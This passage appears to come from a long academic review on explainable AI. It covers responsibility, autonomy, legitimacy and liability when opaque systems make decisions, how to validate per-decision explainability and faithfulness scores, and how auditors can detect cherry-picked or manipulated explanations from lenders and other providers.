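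A person who makes the final decision may also be little more than someone to blame. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) notes that such people may understand the system poorly, be too slow to intervene, or defer to it out of habit. If the clinician has thirty seconds for each patient, an explanation would make her look responsible without giving her real control. Baum and colleagues accept that a responsibility gap may be tolerable where little is at stake or where handing over to a person would take too long, as in some driving emergencies.

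### Explanations for the people affected

The person affected may need an explanation even when no decision has gone wrong. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) gives the example of GOV-1, an imaginary system that selects candidates for all government jobs. It is fair, people trust it, and no team of humans or rival system would choose better. Rejected candidates can have their applications reconsidered, and the government is accountable for mistakes. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers to its questionnaire, so a student who wants a government job can't tell whether to work for higher grades or spend a year abroad, or how much time with family and friends she would have to give up.

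Vaassen concludes that opacity can undermine autonomy, the ability to shape one's life by one's own plans, even when a system has no other fault. The argument rests on a causal account of explanation, in which a factor explains an outcome if changing it while leaving the other causes alone would change the outcome or its probability. A system is opaque to someone to the extent that she is not in a position to grasp such explanations. Vaassen also argues that a job candidate who can't know what would get her the job has less control over whether she gets it, and is therefore less responsible for failing.

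The student needs to know, before she applies, which changes would reliably alter the result. Like the refused loan applicant, she doesn't need an account of the internal computation. Vaassen also wants people to have several realistic options, since one candidate can easily move house and another can't. The argument is strongest for jobs, loans and university places, where people can plan ahead. It is weaker for the man with chest pain, who could have done little that evening to change the recommendation.

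Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, starts instead from the people who hold power. Public bodies and large companies increasingly use computational systems to govern, which for Lazar means setting and enforcing an institution's rules. Governing is acceptable in a democracy only if those who govern follow proper procedures and have authority from the people they govern. Citizens must therefore be able to find out whether both conditions hold, which they can do only if the powerful can explain their decisions.

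Lazar illustrates the point with a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record of the result. One of them orders a resident to pick up some litter. Even if the draw did select the constable, he can't show it, and the resident probably has no reason to obey. A real example is Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme that sent thousands of people demands to repay welfare benefits. The scheme calculated debts by averaging people's incomes, a rule it had no right to apply, and this emerged only when people learned how the calculation worked.

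On this account, the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community, not just to the person affected. They need not explain every decision, provided they could do so if asked, and an explanation of the whole system is sometimes enough. Citizens need to know which rules the system applied, what evidence it used, whether it treated like cases alike, and who authorised it. Much of this information is available even when the model is a neural network. The explainability score for one welfare decision would therefore not show whether the agency had acted legitimately or whether anyone had authorised it to use the system.

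### Whether machines face a double standard

Opponents reply that human decisions are opaque too. Zerilli and colleagues, whose 2019 argument Vaassen summarises, observe that people rely on judges and committees without any deep understanding of how the decision-makers' brains work. A committee that rejects a job applicant may say that her references were unconvincing, but it doesn't describe what happened in its members' brains. Critics who ask for every detail of a network are therefore asking more of machines than of people. Lazar considers the further objection that people often make up their reasons afterwards, so if legitimate power required true explanations, no human institution would have legitimate power either.

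Lazar rejects such a low opinion of human reasoning, but the main reply doesn't depend on whether he is right. An institution can show which procedure it followed, what evidence it considered, what rationale it gave and whether it treated similar cases alike, even if no one knows what its officials were thinking. An institution that uses an algorithm can in principle show the same things.

The comparison with humans is a good argument against demanding a complete account of a network, but not against requiring the kind of reason a committee gives for its decisions. However, a network may have no beliefs or aims for such a reason to describe. Vaassen proposes looking for patterns between inputs and outputs that hold across the situations in which people will use the system. The same test suits committees, because a committee with an implicit racial bias may systematically mark down candidates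 with foreign-sounding names while sincerely giving other reasons.

Others, including Günther and Kasirzadeh as cited by Vaassen, argue that a stricter standard for machines would be justified. Some of Lazar's observations support the same conclusion. Courts in many parts of the United States use COMPAS, a secret program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. If its maker adopted a different definition of fairness, decisions could change in dozens of jurisdictions, whereas no single judge has that much influence. When one system replaces many decision-makers, its mistakes are also less likely to cancel out.

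*Lost in Translation* (Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren, 2023) argues that the law requires officials to give reasons partly because they decide more carefully when they know others will judge them. A model does not change its prediction because someone will later ask for an explanation, so that benefit disappears. This supports extra safeguards for machines, but not necessarily more explanation. The paper argues that explanations from current tools mostly fail to improve decisions, respect the person affected or help her contest the result, but are very good at increasing trust in the system. It urges regulators to reconsider relying on them. This criticism of the tools is weaker when the explanation goes to someone who can overrule the system, like the hospital's clinician, because other people will judge her decision.

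### Reliability instead of explanation

Medicine provides the best examples of justified reliance without explanation. Vaassen reports that London (2019) emphasises that doctors commonly use treatments whose mechanisms neither they nor researchers fully understand. Lazar puts the objection as a choice between a treatment that doctors can explain and one that works better for unknown reasons. Most patients would take the second. Durán and Jongsma likewise hold that tested reliability can justify the use of an opaque medical system.

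Lazar accepts much of this for medicine but denies that it applies in general. Researchers can test treatments in randomised trials, patients often have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients usually want the same outcome. These conditions are often missing elsewhere. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail because a program predicts that he will reoffend, nobody can observe what he would have done if released. Similarly, a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and its interests conflict with theirs.

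Lazar adds that good results are not all that matters when someone governs others. A wise and benign dictator may make excellent decisions, but his subjects still have a reason to remove him. This reply works for decisions by welfare agencies and courts, but it doesn't seem to fit a choice between two drugs.

Even in medicine, evidence that a system is reliable addresses only one of the questions a patient might ask. The clinician can tell the injured man that she followed the system because it had made fewer mistakes than her colleagues in trials. That is a real reason for relying on the recommendation, and it may be enough to show that she isn't to blame, but it doesn't explain why the system recommended sending him home. The trial results don't help the developer prevent similar errors, or help the man find out whether the system ignored one of his symptoms.

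Averages can also hide groups for whom a system is unreliable. Baum and colleagues note that overall statistics may look fine while a system disadvantages women, and that developers often can't test for bias because their data omit characteristics such as sexual orientation. A 2 percent error rate justifies relying on the system for a particular patient only if nothing suggests that he belongs to a group with a much higher rate.

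### If everyone had seen a low score

An explainability score might provide such a sign. Suppose each of the hospital's 10,000 recommendations comes with a score, 1,000 of the scores are low, and the injured man's was one of these. The clinician, the hospital and the developer had all seen his score. Whether the clinician should have followed the recommendation depends on how often low-scoring recommendations are wrong and how well she would have done without them. The table gives three invented possibilities. In each, the system makes 200 errors across the 10,000 cases, and clinicians working alone would make 500.

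| What a low score indicates | System's errors in the 1,000 low-score cases | Clinicians' errors in the same cases | Safer choice in these cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about errors | 20 | 50 | Follow the system |
| A case that is hard for everyone | 110 | 150 | Follow the system, unless more tests are possible |
| A case that is hard only for the system | 110 | 50 | Let the clinician decide |

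If low scores are unrelated to errors, the clinician was right to follow the system, despite the outcome. If low scores mark cases that are hard only for the system, and she knew this, the system's good overall record does not excuse her. If nobody had told her what a low score meant, she couldn't interpret the warning, and most of the fault lies with whoever gave it to her unexplained.

Without the score, she might reasonably have assumed that the system's reasons were sound. She loses that excuse in all three situations, because she knew from the score that she had no good explanation to compare with her own knowledge of the patient. If she also knew about the drug that distorts the blood test, she had a reason to check whether the system had taken it into account.

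The hospital is more responsible than she is, because it sees the scores and outcomes of many patients and can find out which row of the table is true. It also decides whether clinicians have time for a second look. If it displayed the scores for a year without comparing them with the errors, its ignorance of the danger would be its own fault, like that of the person who ignored the electrician, because it could have found out and chose not to.

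The developer could have made the same comparison before selling the system. If it found that low-scoring recommendations were wrong more often and told the hospital, much of the responsibility for what happened next passes to the hospital. A general warning that some recommendations are hard to explain would not shift responsibility in this way, because the hospital couldn't act on it. However, developers might attach low scores to many recommendations mainly to protect themselves, leaving clinicians to take the blame when something goes wrong.

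### Answering for the choice to deploy

Even without scores, the hospital knew that the system would sometimes be wrong and that nobody could say why. It could have kept the old procedure or bought a simpler system. It therefore seems to meet both the knowledge condition and the control condition for its choice to use the system, though not for the particular mistake. If so, the responsibility gap is smaller than Matthias suggests, because there is always an earlier human decision to examine.

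Matthias partly concedes this, allowing that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without properly advertising its dangers. But he treats this as a separate matter and adds that there may have been no safer alternative. Wood and Rebera say that using an opaque system may be negligent if users can foresee that its unpredictability is likely to lead to danger. They also argue, mainly from military examples, that people with good character and trained judgement can use such systems responsibly, even when the systems remain unexplained, if they know enough about what the systems do.

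Baum and colleagues doubt that holding people responsible for deploying a system can fill the responsibility gap. So many people design, approve, buy and run a system that it may be impossible to say who is at fault for a particular output. A well-tested system can fail when several features combine in an unusual way that nobody foresaw. And if the system was the best anyone could have built, the people who chose it did nothing wrong.

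These objections show that deployment doesn't always give the victim someone to blame, but whoever deploys a system still has a duty to answer for that choice. The hospital can say who approved the system, what the trials found and which alternatives it considered. It could defend the system on the grounds that 10,000 patients can expect 200 errors instead of 500. If a transparent model would also have made 200 errors, that defence fails, because the hospital gave up explanations without reducing errors. If a transparent model would have made 250, the hospital would have to argue that avoiding 50 errors was worth more than being able to explain every recommendation. People can reasonably disagree about that.

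Whether this is enough for the victim depends on the kind of wrong. The injured man might accept that any method would have failed some patients and that this one failed fewer. April would be right to refuse a similar answer, because a low overall error rate does not excuse rejecting her for her race. She has a claim to know whether race affected her own result, which even good statistics from the employer don't show.

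### What a claimant has to prove

A court must decide who pays, and the injured man may have to prove facts that only the hospital or developer could know. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) describes three legal routes to compensation, focusing mainly on European law at the time.

| Route | What the claimant has to prove | How opacity gets in the way |
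|---|---|---|
| Fault | The defendant fell below the required standard of care, and this caused the harm | He may be unable to show what a careful developer or user would have done differently |
| Product liability | The product was defective when it went on the market, and the defect caused the harm | A wrong output may come from a defect or from the ordinary limits of the technology |
| Strict liability | A risk for which the defendant is liable led to the harm | He need not show misconduct, so the reason for the output matters much less |

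In the hospital case, a wrong recommendation doesn't by itself prove a defect, since a system with a 2 percent error rate may be working exactly as its maker described. Some courts, mainly in the United States, ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. The man's expert might then have to show that different training data or a different model would have kept him in hospital. The man may also have many possible defendants, including the companies that collected the data, labelled it, trained the model and built it into the hospital's software.

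Fernández Llorca and colleagues examined hypothetical accidents involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools. They concluded that an expert could have considerable difficulty proving fault or a defect even if the defendant cooperated and handed over its documentation, training data and logs. One obstacle is that these systems learn statistical associations, which need not correspond to causes, so they can fail unexpectedly when conditions differ from those in the training data.

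A recorded low score would help the man prove some of these facts. If the hospital's rules required a second clinician to review low-scoring recommendations and nobody did so, the record would be good evidence of carelessness. But he would still have to prove that the review would have prevented his injury. If second clinicians catch only 40 percent of such errors, the missing review probably didn't cause it. A court that requires causation to be more likely than not would then reject the claim, even though someone was at fault. The low score also wouldn't prove that the system was defective, because a weak explanation method could have produced it.

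Fernández Llorca and colleagues report several proposals to make the claimant's task easier. A court could presume that a defect caused the harm unless the defendant shows otherwise, or require the defendant to prove that it was not at fault. Under either rule, a developer that couldn't explain its system would be more likely to lose, and would therefore have a financial reason to make the system's decisions explainable. Strict liability would compensate the man without establishing why the system failed, so it would encourage developers to reduce errors but not necessarily to explain them.

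The law can therefore assign the cost of a harm without an explanation of the decision. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against treating such reforms as a complete solution, because they may not change how the people who build and use these systems understand their obligations. The man might receive full compensation from an insurer even if the hospital never investigated why the system sent him home.

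## Whether a score measures what it claims to measure

A low explainability score could have warned the clinician, or helped the injured man in court, only if it measured something real about the recommendation. This is harder to check than a diagnosis. A hospital eventually finds out whether a patient had a heart attack, but nobody knows the true explanation for a large, opaque network's recommendation, so there is nothing to check the score against.

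Inspecting an explanation does not reliably show whether it is correct. Suppose a tool reports that the system sent the man home because of a printed label in the corner of his chest X-ray. The tool may be wrong about the system, or the system may really rely on the label. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that people cannot confidently tell these cases apart. A sensible-looking explanation is no more reliable, because a faulty tool can make a faulty model look reasonable.

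Dembinsky and colleagues collected 362 publications that propose ways of evaluating explanations without human participants, and sorted the proposals into 41 groups of similar measures. Eighteen groups directly address fidelity and 12 address plausibility. Others cover brevity, stability, computing time and the share of cases a tool can explain. The groups also differ in the access they need. Thirteen use only the explanation and the input, another 13 also use the model's outputs or internal activity, seven alter the input, six alter the model, and two need a special set-up in which the truth is available.

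The largest group, with 119 publications, compares explanations with a supposed truth. This truth is often what human annotators marked as important, so the comparison tests plausibility. Annotators would mark the hull and mast in a picture of a boat, so a faithful explanation of the classifier that relied on water would score low. The review also found that few measures come with a threshold for a good explanation. It did not test the measures against one another.

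### Four kinds of evidence

Psychologists have a similar problem with tests of ability, because they cannot observe ability directly. They look for several kinds of indirect evidence, which also apply to explanations. A score is reliable if repeating the measurement on the same decision by the same system gives much the same result. It should agree with other measures of the same thing, so two measures of faithfulness should rank decisions similarly. It should be distinct from measures of other things, such as the length of the explanation, or it may only be measuring one of those. It should also predict something useful, such as whether the refused applicant would get the loan after making the change in her letter.

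Reliability, agreement with other measures, and successful prediction are each insufficient alone to show that a score measures what it claims to measure. A tool that gives income as the reason for every refusal is perfectly reliable, even when income was not the reason. Two measures may agree because they share a flaw. Successful prediction is the most convincing evidence, but only for the outcome tested.

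### Systems with known rules

Researchers can work around the lack of a ground truth by choosing the rule that a model will learn. In *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) generated random logical formulas with three to ten variables, similar to the lender's rule I and (D or C). They trained a neural network on each formula until it made no mistakes, then compared the attributions from several tools with reference attributions they had computed from the formula.

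That truth is the degree of responsibility of each feature,

$$r = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other features that someone must change first, without altering the result, before changing this feature alters it. If no such set exists, $r$ is 0. For the applicant with sufficient income, a past default and no collateral, the default and the lack of collateral each get 1 and income gets 0. For the man who falls short on all three, each feature gets 1/2, because each needs one other change first.

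The researchers measured how far the attributions were from the truth using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of shares are identical and rises as they differ more. The table gives averages over ten formulas of each kind, all with ten variables.

| Tool | Formulas with AND and OR only | Formulas that may also use NOT and exclusive OR |
|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.046 | 0.072 |
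| DeepLift | 0.072 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| Saliency | 0.146 | 0.122 |
| Shapley values | 0.175 | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.206 | 0.303 |
| Input × gradient | 0.487 | 0.342 |

B-ReX had the lowest divergence at every formula size, but the researchers designed it themselves to estimate the degree of responsibility, which Shapley values do not measure. If signs are ignored, the refused applicant's exact Shapley values assign 26 percent of the total to income and 37 percent to each of the other two features, whereas responsibility assigns 0 percent to income and 50 percent to each of the others. Both calculations are correct, yet the divergence between them is about 0.15 (with logarithms to base 2). The figures in the table therefore reflect both errors and differences in definition.

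Even when the rule is known, which features count as relevant depends on the definition of relevance. An earlier benchmark by Tritscher and colleagues treated a feature as relevant only if it was decisive for its part of the formula. In "true or true", neither half is decisive, so neither is relevant under this definition, but each has a responsibility of 1/2. When Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues repeated that benchmark, B-ReX did best on most formulas. But on one that joined two exclusive ORs with an AND, its top features matched the relevant ones in 64 percent of cases, compared with 77 percent for saliency.

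Responsibility depends only on the formula's inputs and outputs, while Tritscher's relevance also depends on how the formula is written. Neither depends on how the trained network computes its answers. A network trained on the lender's rule could check income first or last, and the benchmark would mark its explanations the same way. The benchmark can therefore test a score that concerns inputs and outputs, but not one for attribution graphs, which describe the network's internal computation.

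### Turning explanations into predictors

Real systems seldom follow a rule that anyone can write down. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) instead test whether a method's explanations contain enough information to reconstruct the model's outputs. For each feature, they draw a curve that shows how its contribution varies with its value. They predict the output for a new case by reading each feature's contribution off its curve and adding these contributions to the average output. Partial dependence plots (PDP) and accumulated local effects (ALE) provide such curves directly. For SHAP and LIME, the researchers build each curve by averaging the feature's attributions across cases where it has similar values.

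The score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the predictor reproduces on unseen cases. A perfect predictor gets 1, one that always predicts the average output gets 0, and one that does worse than that gets a negative score.

If all eight kinds of applicant are equally likely, the lender's average approval probability is 3/8. Sufficient income adds 3/8 to that average, and a past default and a lack of collateral each subtract 1/8. The predictor therefore gives our applicant a 1/2 chance of approval, although the lender always refuses people like her. This is the largest of the predictor's eight errors, yet its $R^2$ across all eight kinds of applicant is 11/15, or about 0.73, the highest that any sum of separate effects can achieve here.

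On 13 real data sets and four kinds of model, SHAP had an average $R^2$ of 0.80, ALE 0.71, PDP 0.70 and LIME 0.54. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each curve, every method's average fell below zero, so the score responds to what the explanations contain. But the order of the methods depended on the data. SHAP was slightly worse than PDP on each of five artificial data sets with independent features, but better than PDP in 12 of 13 cases on the real data, where features are related.

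They also tested how well each predictor ranked real outcomes, using the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The four opaque models averaged 0.917. An interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature and was fitted directly to the outcomes reached 0.900, and the predictor built from SHAP reached 0.895. The researchers take this as some support for using an accurate opaque model with explanations, against Rudin's advice. But the interpretable model did at least as well as anything they reconstructed from explanations, so a lender who would accept an AUC 0.017 lower could use it instead. A high AUC is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because an explanation that credited income might predict repayment well even if the lender's model ignored income.

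A mistake in running the test can make a fidelity score wrong. For some models, the standard LIME software stores its coefficients under one label and a copy with the signs reversed under another. One research team chose the obvious label, which reversed the signs in every local model and turned LIME's positive fidelity score negative. They caught the error during development, and now check that LIME gives a feature a positive coefficient when they know the model's output rises with it.

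Another mistake is to test SHAP explanations by averaging the total SHAP contributions of nearby cases to predict a new case. Each total always equals the model's output for that case minus the model's average output, so invented attributions with the right totals would score exactly as well as real ones.

### Damaging explanations on purpose

Selbæk and Hammer also tested the measures themselves. They added increasing amounts of random noise to the curves, or shuffled them, and recorded how often each measure scored the intact explanations better than the damaged ones, which would happen half the time by chance.

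| Measure | What it looks at | Correct on average | Correct when the curves were shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Whether attributions match the effects of replacing groups of features | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| Predictor $R^2$ | Whether the curves reproduce the model's outputs | 96.7% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | How much the explanation changes with small changes to the input | 95.8% | 95.6% |
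| Infidelity | Errors in predicting the effects of small random changes | 73.8% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | How concentrated the attributions are | 34.6% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | How spread out the attributions are | 32.4% | 28.3% |

Sparseness and complexity scores were usually better for the damaged explanations, because noise tends to enlarge a few attributions, which makes the explanation look more focused. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a short or focused explanation as a good one. Infidelity detected heavy noise well but usually failed to detect shuffled curves, which keep the same effect sizes but attach them to the wrong values.

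Max-sensitivity did well although it measures stability, probably because noise makes the curves jagged. It would not detect a false explanation that barely changes between similar inputs, such as one from a tool that always gives income as the reason. Since the test used only random damage, even the best measures in the table have not been shown to detect a plausible false explanation.

### When measures disagree

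When Selbæk and Hammer ranked the four explanation methods for the same model and data, the rankings from their $R^2$ score had an average rank correlation of 0.45 with those from faithfulness correlation and 0.43 with those from infidelity. The correlations with complexity and sparseness were close to zero. A measure of faithfulness should show this pattern, but the score's agreement with the other two faithfulness measures is only moderate.

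Evidence about individual decisions is more discouraging. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness measures to language models' explanations of their answers to a set of commonsense questions. On average across four models, the measures gave opposite results in 48 percent of cases, about as often as two coin flips would differ.

Such disagreement need not mean that either measurement is inaccurate. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of three standard measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. One of the three is infidelity. The other two are removal tests. Sufficiency is how far the model's support for its output falls when only the named features remain (less is better), and comprehensiveness is how far it falls without them (more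 is better). If removing a feature means averaging over its possible values, the refused applicant's case gives these results:

| Facts named in the letter | Fall in the probability of refusal if only these remain | Fall if someone removes these |
|---|---|---|
| Past default and no collateral | 0 | 3/4 |
| Past default | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| All three facts | 0 | 3/8 |

The letter naming the default and the lack of collateral ties for first on sufficiency and comes first outright on comprehensiveness. The letter with all three facts ranks above the one naming only the default on sufficiency, but below it on comprehensiveness. More careful measurement would not change these rankings, because every number in the table is exact.

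Shanklin and colleagues distinguish differences in specification from disputes about what faithfulness is and from errors of measurement. Whoever chooses a specification has to decide which inputs to compare, which responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results, and then justify each choice by the explanation's purpose. They apply this to the notices in which American lenders must give their principal reasons for refusing credit. Some choices follow from the notice's form and purpose, but others remain open.

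Krishna and colleagues, cited by Selbæk and Hammer, found that explanation methods routinely disagree about which features drove a prediction. LIME and SHAP may give an applicant different reasons because one of them is wrong, or because one describes similar applications and the other compares her with all applicants. Even if they agree, both may be wrong, especially if they query the model on the same unrealistic inputs.

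### Unnatural inputs

Tests that remove features are least trustworthy when the features are related. Suppose an applicant earns £60,000 a year and pays £2,000 a month on a mortgage. To test whether her income mattered, an examiner replaces it with another applicant's £12,000 but leaves the mortgage unchanged, so her yearly payments are now twice her income. If the training data contains no one like this, the output depends on how the model extrapolates. A large change in the output may then reflect only the unusual combination of income and mortgage, not how much income mattered to the original decision.

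Selbæk and Hammer produced this effect deliberately by giving artificial features a correlation of 0.85. Curves from PDP, which combines each value of a feature with other people's values for the other features, reproduced two models built from decision trees well ($R^2$ of 0.89 and 0.91). The curves were less accurate for a neural network and another smooth model ($R^2$ of 0.54 and 0.62). The researchers suggest, but did not test, that trees stay within the range of outputs they learned while smooth models extrapolate beyond it. If so, whether the test is fair to an explanation can depend on the model being explained.

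The obvious remedies have drawbacks. The examiner could draw the replacement income from people with similar mortgages, which keeps the application realistic. But income would then barely change, and might seem irrelevant even if the model relied on it heavily. Similarly, removing one of two redundant features, such as annual income when the file also contains monthly salary, may change nothing. Some researchers remove the feature from the training data and retrain the model. This avoids unnatural inputs, but as Dembinsky and colleagues note, retraining can change the model in uncontrolled ways, and the new model is not the one that refused the applicant.

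### What the impossibility results rule out

Some failures would remain even if every test input were realistic. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that are both complete and linear, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients are. A method is complete if the features' contributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the comparison cases. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's contribution depends only on its own function.

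Suppose, for example, that a system scores applicants on income alone. Completeness requires income's contribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. If her score is 0.4 and the average is 0.5, the contribution is −0.1. Near her income, the score might rise, fall or stay flat as income increases, because the scores of people with very different incomes can still bring the average to 0.5. The correct contribution is −0.1 in all three cases, so she can't tell from it whether earning a little more would raise her score.

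The theorem extends this to many features. Take any two ways in which a model might respond to a feature near the applicant's value, and any test that tries to tell them apart from the attributions. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the probability that the test detects one kind of response when it is present, and specificity is the probability that it correctly reports its absence. Each is taken for the model on which it is lowest. By these measures, a test based on the attributions does no better than a coin toss. The proof assumes that features can take many values, that the comparison cases include some outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the model can behave differently inside and outside that neighbourhood. Neural networks usually meet these conditions, but linear models do not.

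The theorem therefore shows that, without further assumptions about the model, we cannot tell from these attributions alone which change would help or whether a feature is irrelevant. It does not rule out faithful explanations in general. The model's gradient reliably describes the effect of very small changes, and anyone who can choose the inputs can find the effect of a larger change by trying it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model repeatedly.

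The researchers tested whether the least favourable model for SHAP is rare in practice, using eight data sets with ten neural networks for each. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and used the network's actual responses as the truth. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing, both on whether to raise or lower a feature and on whether the output was sensitive to it. LIME and gradients sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

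SHAP ranked first in one evaluation and did little better than chance in another. These results are compatible because Selbæk and Hammer combined thousands of attributions to reconstruct a model's overall behaviour, while Bilodeau and colleagues used one attribution to predict the effect of one change. The refused applicant's question is much closer to the second use.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) argues more broadly that no ranking of correlated features can at once be faithful to each model, stable when someone retrains the model with a different random seed, and complete, meaning that it ranks every feature. In the paper's survey of 77 data sets, 68 percent had unstable rankings. The result mainly concerns average importance across a whole model. If two trained models rely on different features, faithful explanations of them should differ, so this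 instability does not count against a score for a decision by one fixed model.

### Average quality and individual decisions

Suppose a tool gives faithful explanations for 90 of a lender's 100 refusals. A score of 0.9 for every refusal would be accurate on average but would not help find the ten false explanations. A better score might be high for 81 of the 90 faithful explanations and two of the ten false ones. Eight of the 17 refusals with low scores would have false explanations, compared with two of the 83 with high scores. A randomly chosen faithful explanation would score higher than a randomly chosen false one with probability 0.85, counting ties as half.

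A per-decision measure needs evidence of this second kind, and most of the studies above do not provide it. The Boolean benchmark averages over all inputs to a formula. The predictor test gives one $R^2$ for a whole data set, and the damage test checks whether a measure can distinguish an intact set of explanations from a ruined one. Selbæk and Hammer excluded a data set because one model's reconstruction was so poor that it dominated the averages. Excluding it is reasonable when comparing methods, but a lender would want to find such cases.

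A measure that works for comparing explanations may not work for comparing decisions. It may correctly rank two letters explaining the same refusal but fail to rank two different refusals correctly, for instance because it gives lower scores whenever an applicant's file is unusual.

### A protocol for a per-decision score

Suppose the lender has a score that it can compute quickly for every refusal, and wants to know whether low scores identify letters that would mislead applicants. It first defines explanation and chooses the audience, the level of access and the comparison cases. It could then test the score in five steps.

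1. **Plant rules.** The testers write several short rules, some that give refusals with a one-fact reason and others that give refusals needing four facts. They apply the rules to real applicants' records, which keeps the natural relations between features, and train the same kind of model on the results. After confirming that the model follows each rule on unseen records, they compute the true reasons for every refusal. They then score correct letters and plausible false ones. The score should rank correct letters above false ones, and should rank the refusals themselves in the order that the chosen definition implies.

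2. **Repeat the measurement.** With the model fixed, the testers compute each refusal's score 20 times with different random samples. If $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation of the true differences between refusals and $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation between runs for the same refusal, then

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

If the standard deviation of scores is 0.10 between refusals and 0.05 between runs on the same refusal, reliability is 0.80. Averaging four runs per refusal would raise it to 0.94. A score must be reliable to rank refusals, though it may still be wrong.

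3. **Use held-out altered inputs.** The deployed model may have learned patterns that nobody thought to plant, so the testers also need evidence from that model. For each refusal in a sample, they collect altered applications that the explanation tool never used, preferably real records close to the applicant's. They use the letter to predict the model's answer to each one and record the share of correct predictions, along with the share for someone who always predicts refusal. Refusals with low scores should have letters that predict less well.

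4. **Compare the score with the model's confidence.** Confidence often costs nothing to obtain, and a score may simply track it, as computation density does to a small extent. The testers should therefore group refusals with similar confidence and check whether the score still identifies the misleading letters within each group.

5. **Report an error bar for each decision.** If a letter correctly predicts 16 of 20 altered applications, its accuracy is 80 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 58 to 92 percent. With 160 correct out of 200, the interval narrows to between 74 and 85 percent. These intervals cover only the choice of altered applications, so the testers should also rerun the explanation tool and add the variation between runs. If a refusal's interval includes the pass mark, the lender does not yet know whether its letter passes.

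## Whether outsiders can check the explanations they are given

The protocol above suits a lender that wants to know which of its letters mislead people, but a lender that would rather not know also controls everything the protocol needs, including the model, the explanation tool, the altered applications and the score. Such a lender also has a reason to look fair, because a letter revealing that gender counted against an applicant could become evidence in court.

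*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes adversarial situations from cooperative ones. A company that builds a skin cancer tool with the doctors who will use it wants its explanations to be as informative as possible, whereas a bank that has refused a loan gains most from an explanation that nobody can contest. The paper concludes that tools such as LIME and SHAP, which explain a decision after it is made, cannot achieve the law's aims in adversarial situations. Whether that conclusion is right depends largely on what an outsider can verify.

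### Choosing among true explanations

A provider can mislead people without saying anything false. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender that tells a refused applicant, Alice, that it would have accepted her with a higher income and two more years of work. This is true, but the lender would also have accepted her if she had been male. It had claimed to prefer explanations that change the fewest features, so by its own rule it should have given her the one about gender.

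Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it does not rank first, under a rule fixed beforehand, among the explanations that the provider's procedure can produce. An outsider rarely knows when the provider fixed the rule. In one of their examples, a lender refuses a woman of 30 who has a temporary job and earns €25,000. The lender would have accepted her if she earned €28,000 and were male, or if she earned €26,000, had a permanent job and were 31. The explanation that includes gender ranks first if the rule is to change the fewest features, since it changes two rather than three. But if the rule is to minimise distance after putting all features on a common scale, the other explanation ranks first, with a distance of 1.025 against 1.044. The lender can compare the two explanations and then announce the rule that favours the one it prefers.

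A faithfulness score doesn't detect cherry-picking, because a cherry-picked explanation is still true of the model. Hinns and colleagues found that even auditors with full access to the explanation procedure would often fail to detect it. Valid counterfactuals for the same person vary greatly with the method and its settings, and this variation often affects the usual quality measures more than cherry-picking does. An auditor who reruns the stated procedure and gets the same explanation still doesn't know whether the provider chose that procedure for its result. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend standard, reproducible procedures instead of relying on detection afterwards.

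Providers can also manipulate the explanations. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reviews attacks on LIME, SHAP and gradient methods, some of which make an unfair model look fair. Some manipulation can be detected. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) presents a quality measure that, in tests of one known attack, always scored the correct explanation above the misleading ones. An attacker who knew about the measure might be better at evading it.

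### Checking explanations against other people's decisions

Refused applicants could pool their letters and look for contradictions. If one letter gives a past default and a lack of collateral as the reason for a refusal, no other applicant with both should have received a loan. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg worked out how many cases such a check needs. Their auditor receives a random sample of cases, each with its decision, the explanation, and the range of cases that explanation covers, and cannot request anything else.

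The auditor first picks a threshold $\gamma$ for local loss, the share of cases in a region that the explanation gets wrong. She then tries to estimate the explainability loss, which is the share of people whose explanations reach or exceed that threshold:

$$L_\gamma = \Pr_{x}\big(\text{local loss at } x \ge \gamma\big)$$

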